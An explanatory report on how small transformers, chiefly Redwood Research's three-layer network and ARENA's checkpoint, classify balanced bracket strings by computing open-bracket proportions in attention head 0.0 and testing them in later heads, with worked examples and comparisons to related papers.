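# How small transformers decide whether parentheses are balanced

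## The task and the network that was studied

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what computation it carries out. No one has yet fully explained a large transformer in this way, so researchers also practise on small ones that learn a single task with a known answer. One such task is to say whether a string of round brackets is balanced. The best-studied network for this task comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose researchers published their analysis of it in 2022. According to that analysis, the network calculates, for each position in the string, what share of the brackets from there to the end are opening ones, and then runs two checks on those shares.

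Researchers chose this task because it is trivial for an ordinary program. They know the correct rule in advance, so they can compare it with what they find inside the network. High accuracy alone would not show that the network uses this rule. *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, arena-in-12-weeks' course page on networks of this kind, warns that a model can get every answer right by a method other than the one its investigators expected.

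### Balanced strings and two ways to check them

A string of brackets is balanced when every bracket in it can be paired, each `(` with a later `)`. The textbook check reads the string from left to right and keeps a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one at each `(` and goes down by one at each `)`. The string is balanced if the counter never drops below zero and ends at zero. If it drops below zero, a `)` has no earlier `(` left to pair with, and if it ends above zero, at least one `(` is unpaired.

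*Patterning* (2026), a paper about other networks trained on this task, states the first condition in terms of prefixes. A prefix is the part of the string from the first bracket up to some point, and every prefix must contain at least as many `(` as `)`. The paper puts strings that have equal numbers of `(` and `)` but break this rule in a separate category, "equal-count".

The examples throughout this report are three strings of six brackets. `(()())` is balanced. `())(()` has three brackets of each kind, but it is unbalanced because its third bracket has no open bracket to close, which takes the counter to −1. `(()(()` is unbalanced because it has four `(` and only two `)`, so its counter never goes below zero but finishes at 2.

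The same check works from the right-hand end, and Redwood's researchers concluded that their network does something close to this. The suffix at position i is the part of the string from bracket i to the last bracket, and its elevation is the number of `)` minus the number of `(`. A suffix with negative elevation contains a `(` that no later `)` closes. A string is balanced when no suffix has negative elevation and the whole string has elevation zero. Redwood's researchers say neither direction is better, and guess that their network works from the right because it has to produce its output at the far left.

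The network does not keep elevation itself. It keeps the open proportion, p_i, which is the share of brackets in the suffix at position i that are `(`. The two quantities are closely tied. If a suffix of length L contains k opening brackets, then p_i = k/L, the number of closing brackets is L − k, and

elevation = (L − k) − k = L − 2k = L(1 − 2p_i).

So elevation is zero exactly when p_i = 0.5, and negative exactly when p_i is above 0.5. The two checks become a pair of tests on proportions. The equal-count test asks whether p_1 = 0.5, position 1 being the first bracket. The elevation test, which Redwood's write-up calls the "horizon" test, asks whether p_i is at most 0.5 at every position. (One sentence of the write-up has the inequality backwards and fails strings whose proportion falls below 0.5. Its formulas have it the right way round.)

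| String | Counter, left to right | Elevation at positions 1 to 6 | Open proportion at positions 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1/2, 2/5, 1/4, 1/3, 0, 0 |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 | 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 0 |
| `(()(()` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 | −2, −1, 0, −1, 0, 1 | 2/3, 3/5, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 0 |

Converting an elevation to a proportion preserves its sign, but the longer the suffix, the closer the same elevation puts the proportion to 0.5. An elevation of −1 gives a proportion of 2/3 when the suffix has three brackets, and 20/39, or about 0.513, when it has thirty-nine. A network that works with proportions therefore has to detect very small differences from 0.5 on long strings.

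In the table, `(()(()` passes the prefix check and fails the suffix check, so the two checks can disagree. Write B_i for the counter after i brackets and T for its final value. The suffix at position i starts after the first i − 1 brackets, so its surplus of `(` is T − B_(i−1). Its elevation is its surplus of `)`, which is B_(i−1) − T. When the string has as many `(` as `)`, T is zero and the elevation at position i equals the counter just before that position. The two checks then use the same numbers and must agree. For example, in `())(()` the counter is −1 after the third bracket, and the elevation is −1 at the fourth.

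When the totals differ, the checks can disagree in either direction. A surplus of `(` always fails the suffix check, because the elevation of the whole string is −T, but it may pass the prefix check, as `(()(()` does. A surplus of `)` always fails the prefix check and may pass the suffix check: `())` has elevations 1, 2 and 1. None of this changes the final verdict, since the equal-count test rejects every such string anyway. It does matter for sorting unbalanced strings by the test they fail. `(()(()` fails both the equal-count test and the elevation test, and any string that fails the equal-count test alone must have too many `)`. arena-in-12-weeks draws the same distinction in code and uses `(()(()` as its example of a string on which the prefix and suffix checks part ways. (The page counts `(` as +1 in its suffix check, so its signs are the reverse of those used here.)

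### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer takes a row of tokens as input. The bracket network has five kinds of token: the two brackets, [BEGIN], [END], and [PAD], which fills out short inputs. At each numbered position in the row, the network keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector starts as a learned code for the token combined with a code for the position. Each later component reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

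Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. At position i, a head computes a score for every position j it may look at. A function called softmax turns those scores into attention weights a_ij, which are positive and add up to one. Each position j also supplies a value v_j, a vector that the head computes from what the residual stream holds there. The head then adds to the residual stream at position i the weighted average

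output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.

The attention weights determine which positions a head takes information from, and the values determine what that information is. The values here include the head's final output matrix, which can be applied before or after the averaging because it is linear. *Interpretability* follows a 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues in treating these as two circuits that researchers can analyse separately.

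The attention weights always sum to one, so a head computes averages rather than totals. If it attends evenly to ten brackets or to forty, its output reflects the share that are `(` but does not directly give their number. This makes the open proportion a natural quantity for a transformer to compute, whereas a program would keep a count.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The units that apply the function are called neurons. With ReLU, a common choice of function, a neuron outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. A few of these neurons can turn a smoothly varying quantity into a nearly yes-or-no answer, as a test like "is p_i above 0.5?" requires.

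The network applies layer normalisation before each attention layer and each MLP. This step subtracts the mean of a position's vector from each entry, divides by the standard deviation of the entries, and applies a learned scale and shift. In this arrangement, called "pre-layernorm", the next component receives the normalised copy and the residual stream is unchanged. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the effect of one head's output depends partly on what every other component has already added to the stream. Any attempt to attribute a verdict to a particular head has to account for this dependence.

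At the end of the network, a final normalisation and a matrix turn the vector at a chosen position into logits, which are raw scores for the possible answers. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. A language model, as the blog Made of Bugs describes, produces one logit for every vocabulary entry at every position. A bracket classifier needs only two logits per sequence, one for balanced and one for unbalanced. The probability of "balanced" depends only on the difference between them, and approaches one as the balanced logit rises further above the unbalanced one.

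### Redwood's network and its training data

Redwood's network has three layers, each with two attention heads followed by an MLP. Head 2.1 means layer 2, head 1, with both numbers counted from zero, so the six heads run from 0.0 to 2.1.

Redwood's network has no causal mask, which most language models use to stop each position from attending to later ones. Each position can attend to the brackets on both sides of it, and only padding tokens are masked. The right-to-left method requires this because each bracket must attend to everything after it. "Right to left" refers to which brackets are included in each proportion, not to the order of computation. A transformer processes all positions at once, so one head can compute every p_i in a single step.

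The input holds up to 40 brackets. [BEGIN] is at position 0, the brackets start at position 1, [END] follows the last bracket, and padding brings the total to 42 tokens. The network outputs its classification at position 0, so information about the brackets must reach that position through attention heads.

Redwood trained the network on 100,000 strings, each labeled only as balanced or unbalanced. Redwood did not build elevation, proportions or separate tests into the training. About 92% of the strings were random, with an even number of brackets. The rest were special cases (the empty string and strings of odd length) and strings that other models had misclassified.

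Of the 2^40 possible strings of 40 brackets, 6,564,120,420 are balanced, or about 0.6%. A network that always answered "unbalanced" would be right about 99.4% of the time on random strings of that length, which is presumably why Redwood added balanced strings until they made up about 26% of the data. The write-up's appendix also describes the training set as "class-balanced", which would normally mean an even split, but the 26% figure fits the other numbers better. When the researchers randomly shuffled the network's outputs among the inputs, accuracy fell to 61%. A 26/74 split predicts 0.26² + 0.74², or about 61.5%, while an even split predicts 50%.

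The network reaches 99.99% accuracy and a loss of 0.0003 on the random strings. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, so a loss of 0.0003 corresponds to a typical q of about 0.9997. Redwood ran its experiments only on these strings, not on the adversarial ones, where the network performs worse. The write-up describes the random strings as part of the training mixture and mentions no held-out set, so both figures measure performance on the kind of string the network trained on. Few random strings resemble `())(()`, which begins with `(` and has as many `(` as `)` but fails the elevation test, so a network could score well overall while misclassifying some strings of this kind.

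### From Redwood to the ARENA exercises

Redwood's researchers first dissected the network in unpublished work and described in words what each part does. They later turned that description into precise claims and tested them with causal scrubbing, a method of swapping internal activations between inputs. The published write-up reports those tests and begins with a summary of the earlier description. It belongs to a group of posts that, according to Redwood Research, includes a main post on the method and another on a small language model. *Causal Scrubbing*, Wache's index of writing on the method, lists nine authors for the bracket post, including Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Tao Lin.

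The bracket work also helped Redwood Research recruit. On 27 October 2022, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) invited applicants to a winter programme that would produce more explanations of the same sort. On the programme's page, Redwood names balanced parenthesis classification as one of three investigations that serve as examples for participants to follow.

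A bracket classifier then became a standard exercise through ARENA, a training programme for people moving into AI alignment research. ARENA supplies a checkpoint, meaning a file of trained weights, and students work through part of the circuit in its notebook. arena-in-12-weeks, a third party's guide to the ARENA notebooks, describes a network with three layers, two heads per layer, layer normalisation before each component, no causal mask, and a classification read from position 0. According to the guide, the residual stream in ARENA's checkpoint has a width of 56, meaning 56 numbers at each position, and each MLP has 56 ReLU neurons.

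ARENA's checkpoint is probably Redwood's network, but this has not been proven. The architecture matches, though anyone could train a second network to the same design. ARENA may have got the network through Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamp, which ran in January and August 2022 and was part of the basis for ARENA's curriculum. The best evidence is that the same numbered heads have the same roles in both descriptions. Head 0.0 tallies the brackets, head 2.0 deals mainly with unequal totals and head 2.1 deals mainly with negative elevation. Which head in a layer gets the number 0 is an accident of training, so two separate networks that had both learned this division of labour would agree on the numbers only about one time in four, and a separate network might well have divided the work differently. Proof would take a statement from either organisation or a comparison of the weights,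 and Redwood promised code in its write-up but did not link to any. Measurements on ARENA's checkpoint are therefore best treated as evidence about a network that closely resembles Redwood's and may be the same one.

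## Tracing the verdict back to three attention heads

Redwood's researchers worked backwards from the network's answer. They first looked for the components that influence the answer at the last step, and then for where those components got their information.

The network gives its answer at position 0. Apart from constants, the vector there is the sum of ten terms: the starting code, the outputs of six attention heads and the outputs of three MLPs. Position 0 always holds [BEGIN], so the starting code is the same for every string, and any difference between strings must come from the other nine terms. Direct attribution estimates how far one of these terms, by itself, pushes the answer towards "balanced" or "unbalanced".

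### Splitting the answer into pushes

Call the ten terms x_1 to x_10, and let w be the final matrix's weights for "balanced" minus its weights for "unbalanced". Without the final layer normalisation, the logit difference (the "balanced" logit minus the "unbalanced" one) would be

w · (x_1 + … + x_10) = w · x_1 + … + w · x_10.

Each component's push would be its own w · x_k, and the pushes would add up exactly to the answer.

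Layer normalisation complicates this because its divisor, the standard deviation σ, depends on all ten terms. Its other steps are linear, so modified weights w′ can absorb them, and the push of component k becomes w′ · x_k / σ. The pushes for any one string can still be summed, but a component that writes a large vector irrelevant to the answer can weaken every other push by raising σ.

For example, suppose σ is 4 and w′ applied to the whole sum gives 8, of which one head supplies 4. The logit difference is 8/4 = 2, and the head's push is 4/4 = 1. Without the head, the other terms supply 4, but σ might fall to 2.5, making the logit difference 4/2.5 = 1.6. Removing the head would then change the logit difference by 0.4, less than half the head's estimated push.

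Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For each attention head, they calculated the push with σ fixed at its recorded value, then subtracted the head's output, recalculated σ, and measured the change in the logit. Across 1,000 passages, the average gap between the push and the change was 49% of the average size of the change. In a version of the model they fine-tuned to divide by a constant instead of σ, the gap was zero.

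An error of that size may not spoil the overall pattern. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared a similar shortcut with a method that recalculates the normalisation, and found that the results differed only in magnitude. The direction of a push is therefore probably more reliable than its exact size. Neither result necessarily applies to the bracket network, whose final sum has only ten terms. One head may make up a larger share of that sum than in GPT-2 Small, and so have more effect on σ.

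### Two ways to handle the normalisation

Redwood's method does not hold σ fixed. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a single document that includes the bracket write-up, express the network's output as f(x_2.0 + y). Here x_2.0 is the output of head 2.0 at the start position, y is the sum of all the other terms, and f is the final normalisation and linear layer, which gives the log-probability that the string is balanced. The attribution for head 2.0 is

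E_y′[ f(x_2.0 + y′) ],

where E_y′ means the average over y′, and y′ is the sum of the other terms on a random string from the dataset.

To score head 2.0 on `())(()`, for example, a researcher runs the network on that string and records the head's output at position 0. The researcher then runs the network on a random string, adds the recorded output to the sum of the other nine terms from that run, and applies f. The attribution is the average result over many random strings. The researchers scored head 2.1 in the same way.

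Redwood's formula holds a head's output fixed and varies the other terms, so it measures something slightly different from the test by Baroni and colleagues, who removed a head and left the rest of the model unchanged. The formula uses the real normalisation each time, but it creates sums that may never occur in an ordinary run, such as head 2.0's output on a balanced string added to the other terms from a very unbalanced one.

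Using log-probabilities also gives some random strings more influence than others. Raising the logit difference from −6 to −4 increases the log-probability of "balanced" by almost 2, while raising it from 4 to 6 increases it by less than 0.02. The average therefore mostly reflects random strings whose other terms point towards "unbalanced", and about three-quarters of the dataset is unbalanced. Chan and colleagues report that other attribution methods, including one that treats the normalisation as linear, gave similar results, so their findings are less likely to depend on these details.

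The ARENA exercises treat the final normalisation as linear, on what is probably the same network. arena-in-12-weeks describes this as a local linear approximation. A least-squares fit can supply one by taking the vectors that enter and leave the normalisation on many strings, and finding the matrix L and constant vector b for which Lx + b comes closest to the output. The contribution of component k, whose output is x_k, is then w · Lx_k. Since L is the same for every string, this measures how far each component's output points in one fixed direction.

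Such a fit works well if σ varies little from string to string, but otherwise its error differs between strings. According to the guide, the approximation can hide a real path through the network or exaggerate a weak one.

### The three heads

Redwood's researchers concluded that, of the model's six heads and three MLPs, only heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 make important direct contributions to the answer. They link heads 1.0 and 2.0 to the tests for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and for an opening first bracket, and head 2.1 to the elevation test.

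A component's direct contribution is the part of its effect that reaches the final normalisation without passing through any later head or MLP. An important component can therefore have a small direct contribution. The clearest example is head 0.0, which is not among the three but, on Redwood's account, computes the open proportions that both tests rely on. The MLPs in the first two layers turn those proportions into test results at the bracket positions. Later heads then carry the results to position 0, which is the only one of these steps that direct attribution measures.

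The network also may not need every head that pushes its output strongly. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 seem to provide much the same information, so the network might classify many strings correctly with only one of them.

The published attributions cover only part of the three-head claim. Redwood's write-up plots attributions for heads 2.0 and 2.1, reports similar results for heads 1.0 and 2.0, and gives no attributions for the components it sets aside. The evidence for setting them aside comes from separate experiments in which the researchers swapped activations between inputs.

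### Head 2.0 plotted against head 2.1

The researchers plotted each string as a point, with head 2.0's attribution on the horizontal axis and head 2.1's on the vertical axis. Positive values mean a push towards "balanced". They then sorted the strings by two tests. One was the elevation test. The other was the combined count test, which a string passes if it has as many `(` as `)` and also begins with `(`. (The write-up calls this the "count(" test.)

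If head 2.0 ran the combined count test perfectly and head 2.1 ran the elevation test perfectly, the points would form four clusters, one in each quarter of the plot. The table compares this prediction with the result. Its example strings illustrate each group but do not come from the plot.

| Group | Example | Share of all 40-bracket strings | Predicted push of head 2.0 | Predicted push of head 2.1 | Result |
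|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | `(()())` | 0.6% | balanced | balanced | As predicted |
| Fails only the combined count test | `(())))` | 12% | unbalanced | balanced | As predicted |
| Fails only the elevation test | `())(()` | 6% | balanced | unbalanced | Head 2.0 pushes about half towards "unbalanced" |
| Fails both tests | `(()(()` | 82% | unbalanced | unbalanced | Head 2.1 pushes some towards "balanced" |

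The shares follow from two standard counts. Of the 2^40 strings, 12.5% pass the elevation test, and half as many pass the combined count test. Subtracting the balanced strings, which pass both, leaves 12% that pass only the elevation test and 6% that pass only the combined count test. Redwood's dataset has different proportions because it includes extra balanced strings.

The third group shows that head 2.0 does more than the combined count test. Strings in this group pass that test, so a head that ran only the test would push them all towards "balanced". The extra push towards "unbalanced" helps the network, because these strings are unbalanced, but it contradicts the simple description of the head. Redwood's researchers have some initial evidence that head 1.1 detects certain elevation failures and passes the information to head 2.0.

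In the fourth group, head 2.1 misses some strings that a perfect elevation test would catch. Many of these end in `(` but contain far more `)` than `(`. The network can still reject them because head 2.0 responds to the unequal totals.

The figure of "about half" depends on where the plot puts zero, which the write-up leaves unclear. Its formula gives the average of a log-probability, which can never be positive, yet the plot has positive values. The researchers must have subtracted a baseline or plotted a different quantity, such as a logit difference. A different zero would change how many points count as pushes towards "unbalanced", but not where the groups lie relative to one another. The third group would still be spread out along head 2.0's axis instead of sitting with the balanced strings.

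The ARENA version of the plot avoids part of this problem. It shows 3,604 strings, and its axes measure the push towards "unbalanced", so the signs are the reverse of Redwood's. The balanced strings sit near the origin and so provide a reference point. Strings with unequal totals lie mainly along head 2.0's axis, and strings with negative elevation lie mainly along head 2.1's. Both heads push strings that have both faults towards "unbalanced". arena-in-12-weeks describes the two roles as overlapping, which agrees with Redwood's finding that neither head performs only one test.

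The ARENA plot leaves out every string that begins with `)`. For the remaining strings, the equal-count test and the combined count test always give the same result, so the plot cannot show whether head 2.0 also responds to the first bracket. Redwood's plot can show this because it includes strings that begin with `)`. When Redwood sorted the points by the equal-count test alone, many strings passed the test, but head 2.0 still pushed them towards "unbalanced", and these strings began with `)`.

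In both plots, a hand-written rule assigns each string to a group. The rule doesn't depend on the network, so the pattern could not have come from fitting the groups to the network's activations.

The evidence is weaker because the tests usually agree. If head 2.1 responded only to unequal totals, it would still agree with the elevation test on about 76% of all 40-bracket strings. Only strings that fail just one test can distinguish the two explanations. On strings that fail only the combined count test, head 2.1 consistently pushes towards "balanced", as it should if it checks elevation. A head that responded to any difference in totals would have pushed many of them towards "unbalanced".

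Even four perfect clusters would show only that each head's contribution to the verdict varies with the result of a test. The head might be responding to some other property that usually accompanies that result. Redwood's formula combines outputs from different strings at the final step, but it never changes a head's input, so it can't determine which property the head responds to. Determining that requires an intervention, in which researchers replace an activation inside the network and check whether the answer changes as their explanation predicts. arena-in-12-weeks suggests doing this with head 0.0, from which the later heads are supposed to get their information, but reports no result.

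## How the first attention layer computes the proportion of open brackets

According to Redwood, heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 all rely on the open proportions that head 0.0 computes. Redwood relied mostly on the network's weights to work out how head 0.0 does this. First-layer heads are the easiest to analyse this way because no earlier component has moved information between positions.

### What a first-layer attention score depends on

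When head 0.0 runs, the vector at each position contains only the codes for the token and the position. Layer normalisation divides this vector by a number that depends only on that token and position, so it doesn't cause the difficulty here that it causes for direct attribution.

To get the score for a pair of positions, the head multiplies the vector at position i by one matrix to make a "query" and the vector at position j by another matrix to make a "key". The score is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by a constant. In the first layer, the score is therefore a function of only four inputs:

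s(query token, query position, key token, key position).

In the first layer, a head's attention score between two brackets depends only on the kind and position of each, not on the other brackets in the string. With two kinds of bracket and 40 positions, there are 2 × 40 × 2 × 40 = 6,400 possible scores between brackets. A list of these, plus the scores involving [BEGIN] and [END], would give the head's scores on every possible string. No such list exists for a head in a later layer, because its scores depend on everything that earlier components have added to the residual stream.

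Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik).

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores for the same query. Two keys with equal scores get equal weights, and a key that scores 3 lower than another gets about a twentieth of the other key's weight.

### Even attention to the rest of the string

Redwood's researchers noticed that when the query token is `(`, the score hardly changes with the kind of bracket at the key position. For every pair of positions i and j,

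s(`(`, i, `(`, j) ≈ s(`(`, i, `)`, j).

The attention weights from a `(` therefore depend almost entirely on its position and on the length of the string, which determines how many positions share the attention. If two strings of 40 brackets both have a `(` at position 12, the attention weights from that position are nearly the same in both, whatever the other 39 brackets are.

For strings of 40 brackets, the expected attention weights form a roughly upper triangular pattern. With query positions as rows and key positions as columns, most of the weight lies on or to the right of the diagonal. Each `(` therefore attends mainly to itself and the brackets after it, in roughly equal amounts, although some attention goes to earlier positions.

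The network has no causal mask, so it had to learn this one-sided pattern from its position codes. According to arena-in-12-weeks, the codes in ARENA's checkpoint are sinusoidal, meaning that they hold the values of sine and cosine waves of various frequencies at each position. Codes of this kind make a one-sided pattern possible because

sin(ωj) cos(ωi) − cos(ωj) sin(ωi) = sin(ω(j − i)),

and the dot product of a query and a key can produce the left-hand side. If the wave is slow enough, the result is positive whenever j comes after i and negative whenever it comes before. Several such waves added together can approximate a step from low scores to high ones. This explains how a head could learn the pattern, not how head 0.0 does it. Redwood's researchers describe the pattern without tracing it to particular parts of the position codes.

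Ideally, a `(` whose suffix has L brackets gives each of them a weight of 1/L. The real pattern is imperfect, and the researchers expect this to explain some of the network's errors. For example, suppose a suffix has 19 brackets of each kind, and the `(` are at positions that get 5% more attention than those of the `)`. The `(` then receive 1.05/2.05, or about 51.2%, of the attention. A suffix of 39 brackets with one `(` too many has a true open proportion of 20/39, or about 51.3%. The head could therefore write almost the same thing in both cases, though only the second suffix has negative elevation.

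If the head gave every `(` 5% more attention than every `)`, regardless of position, a suffix with equal numbers of each would always give a proportion of 51.2%, and later layers could use that value as their threshold. They cannot correct as easily for attention that varies by position, because the error then depends on how the brackets are arranged.

### Opposite vectors for the two kinds of bracket

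In the first layer, a bracket's value vector also depends only on the token and the position. For token t at position j, Redwood's researchers calculated

h_(t,j) = W_O (W_V LN(e_(t,j)) + b_V).

Here e_(t,j) is the initial embedding of token t at position j, and LN is layer normalisation. W_V and b_V are the head's value matrix and bias, and W_O is its output matrix. Computing this for both kinds of bracket at 40 positions gives 80 vectors.

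The researchers averaged the 40 vectors for `(` to get h_open and the 40 vectors for `)` to get h_close. They then compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Comparison | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Each `(` vector with h_open | at least 0.994 | at most 6.3° |
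| Each `)` vector with h_close | at least 0.995 | at most 5.7° |
| h_open with h_close | −0.995 | 174.3° |

Each `(` adds a vector pointing in nearly the same direction to the head's output, wherever the bracket stands, and each `)` adds one pointing in nearly the opposite direction. If these directions varied with position, the output would depend on where the brackets were as well as on how many there were of each kind.

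But cosine similarity ignores length. A `(` whose vector pointed in the same direction as the others but was twice as long would count double in the average. The researchers conclude that these vectors do not depend on position, but the similarities they report show this only for direction.

The account of ARENA's checkpoint agrees in outline. arena-in-12-weeks describes a head 0.0 that attends roughly evenly to the suffix and writes `(` and `)` in opposing directions, though it gives no figures. (The guide also credits the residual stream with combining these contributions into a tally. In fact the head has already combined them in its weighted average, and the residual stream only receives the result.)

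### From an average to a single number

Suppose that a `(` at position i spreads its attention perfectly evenly over its suffix. The `(` in that suffix then receive a share p_i of the attention and the `)` receive the remaining 1 − p_i, so the head's output is approximately

p_i h_open + (1 − p_i) h_close.

This leaves out the attention that goes to [BEGIN] and [END], which Redwood's researchers found makes no noticeable difference to the output.

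A little algebra reduces the output to one number. Let m be the midpoint of the two vectors, (h_open + h_close)/2, and let d be half the difference between them, (h_open − h_close)/2. Then h_open = m + d and h_close = m − d, and the output becomes

p_i (m + d) + (1 − p_i)(m − d) = m + (2p_i − 1) d.

The midpoint m is the same for every string, so it carries no information about the brackets. It is also small. If h_open and h_close are equally long, a cosine similarity of −0.995 makes m only about 5% as long as d. Dropping it gives the approximation that Redwood's researchers call φ:

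φ(p) = (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2.

All possible values of φ lie on one line through zero. A suffix containing only `(` gives d, a suffix containing only `)` gives −d, and a suffix with equal numbers of both gives zero.

The output changes linearly with p because it is a weighted average of h_open and h_close, and this would be true of any two vectors. Because these two are opposites, their midpoint is close to zero, so the direction of the output shows which kind of bracket is in the majority.

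The same quantity can be written in terms of elevation. Since elevation equals L(1 − 2p_i), the factor 2p_i − 1 equals −elevation/L, and

φ(p_i) = −(elevation / L) d.

The head's output therefore points along d exactly when the elevation is negative, which is the condition the elevation test must detect. Redwood's researchers later tested φ by swapping activations.

### The calculation on one string

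For `())(()`, the string that has equal totals but fails the elevation test, φ takes these values:

| Position | Bracket | Suffix | Open proportion | φ | Majority in the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `())(()` | 3/6 | 0 | neither |
| 2 | `)` | `))(()` | 2/5 | −d/5 | `)` |
| 3 | `)` | `)(()` | 2/4 | 0 | neither |
| 4 | `(` | `(()` | 2/3 | +d/3 | `(` |
| 5 | `(` | `()` | 1/2 | 0 | neither |
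| 6 | `)` | `)` | 0 | −d | `)` |

At position 4, the suffix is `(()`, so each of its three brackets gets a third of the attention. The two `(` contribute about d/3 each and the `)` contributes about −d/3, so the total is about d/3. This is the only positive value in the table, and it occurs where the elevation is −1. At position 1, the contributions cancel, which is correct for a string with three brackets of each kind.

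For the balanced string `(()())`, the six values are 0, −d/5, −d/2, −d/3, −d and −d, none of them positive. For `(()(()`, they are d/3, d/5, 0, d/3, 0 and −d. The value at position 1 is positive because the whole string has more `(` than `)`. The last three values are the same as for `())(()`, since both strings end in `(()` and φ at a position depends only on the brackets from there to the end.

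The magnitude of φ is a poor guide to how badly a string fails. The lone `)` at the end of `())(()` produces the largest magnitude in the table, although nothing is wrong at that position. One surplus `(` in a suffix of 39 brackets gives only d/39, but later layers have to treat that value as a failure while accepting zero and every negative value.

### Why the analysis may need only the opening brackets

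The table applies φ at all six positions, but Redwood's detailed analysis covers only positions that hold a `(`, which are 1, 4 and 5 in `())(()`. The finding that attention does not depend on the kind of bracket at the key position therefore applies only to `(` queries. In their summary, the researchers claim more broadly that the head attends roughly evenly to what follows at every query position, but their analysis of the scores does not establish this for `)`.

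This gap may matter less than it seems. The argument below is based on the rules of the task, not on measurements of the network.

Reading the string from right to left, elevation starts at zero, rises by one at each `)` and falls by one at each `(`. It can become negative only by falling, so the first negative value must occur at a `(`. Checking only the `(` positions is therefore enough to detect any negative elevation. In `)((`, for example, the elevations from left to right are −1, −2 and −1. The `)` has negative elevation, but so do both `(`.

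The equal-count test uses only position 1, and the analysis applies when that position holds a `(`. A string that starts with `)` is unbalanced however many of each bracket it contains, so the network can reject it without an accurate value of p_1. Redwood's researchers found that the network checks the first bracket separately.

Accurate proportions at the `(` positions contain enough information for the right answer, but the output at the `)` positions could still cause errors. If head 0.0 wrote something resembling a negative elevation at a `)`, later components might classify a balanced string as unbalanced. So either the output at a `)` must be harmless, or later components must treat the two kinds of position differently. They could, because the residual stream at each position still contains the code for the token there.

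### Why a head averages instead of counting

An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one token at a time, can keep a running count by updating a stored value at each bracket. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, point out that a transformer has no equivalent, because it starts its computation afresh at each position. Attention can combine information from many brackets at once, but only as an average.

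Bhattamishra and colleagues show that losing the total count can make an apparently simple task impossible. The task is to recognise balanced strings whose brackets nest only to a fixed depth. In an opening run of `(`, the open proportion is always 1, so a network with a causal mask but no position codes produces the same output at every point and cannot tell when the run has reached the maximum depth. Such a network cannot do the task for any depth limit above one, even though it can handle balanced strings with no limit.

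To turn p_i into a count, a network would have to multiply 2p_i − 1 by L. It could get L from the position codes and the place where the string ends, but multiplying two varying quantities is awkward for an MLP, whose ReLU neurons add and threshold their inputs. The bracket task does not require this step, because both tests depend only on whether elevation is zero or negative, which p_i already determines.

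Similar comparisons of relative numbers occur in language models. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes "counting rules" in attention heads. Some earlier tokens promote a feature of a head's output and others suppress it. Both kinds share a fixed amount of attention, so whether the feature appears depends on how many there are of one kind relative to the other. Friedman and colleagues isolated a few examples in GPT-2 Small, which shows that such rules occur there but not that they are common.

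### The same ratio in other networks

Two years before Redwood published its analysis, Bhattamishra and colleagues had shown on paper how a transformer could use averaging to recognise balanced strings. Their design gives `(` the vector [+1, −1] and `)` the vector [−1, +1]. It sets the key matrix to zero, so every score is zero and softmax gives equal weight to every position that the causal mask allows. At position i, the average is

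[B_i / i, −B_i / i],

where B_i is the left-to-right counter after i brackets. The counter measures the depth of nesting, so this is a ratio of depth to length. Redwood's head writes elevation divided by length, with the sign reversed, which is the same kind of ratio calculated from the other end of the string.

The researchers then checked whether trained networks had learned anything similar. One of their tasks, Shuffle-2, uses two kinds of bracket, each of which must balance separately, so `([)]` is valid. They trained networks only on valid strings, to predict at each position which characters could legally come next. In the smallest network that generalised well, the attention weights were uniform, and the vectors for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. Coordinates of the attention output correlated with the depth-to-length ratios at about 0.99.

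This makes it less likely that Redwood's result is a quirk of one network, since networks with a different architecture and training task also showed even attention and opposite values. The networks differ in how they restrict attention to one side of each position. Bhattamishra and colleagues used a causal mask, which does this automatically, and their networks generalised best without position codes. After training on strings of up to 50 characters, a network without them scored 93.0% on Shuffle-2 strings of 101 to 150 characters, while one with a separate code for each position scored 63.3%. Head 0.0 has no causal mask, so it needs position codes.

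Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, extend the 2020 design into a two-layer network that checks a whole string. They specify its weights by hand and do not train it. Attention in the first layer computes B_i / i, and an MLP converts any negative value into an error,

E_i = max(0, −B_i / i).

The second layer averages these errors. The string is balanced if both the average error at the last position and B_n / n, the ratio for the whole string of n brackets, are zero.

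Yang and colleagues also use `())(()` as an example of an unbalanced string. Their first layer would give it the ratios 1, 0, −1/3, 0, 1/5 and 0. The only error is 1/3, at the third bracket, which averages to 1/18 over the six positions. Redwood's right-to-left calculation also gives a failure of size 1/3, at the fourth bracket. The sizes match because reversing `())(()` and swapping the two kinds of bracket gives the same string.

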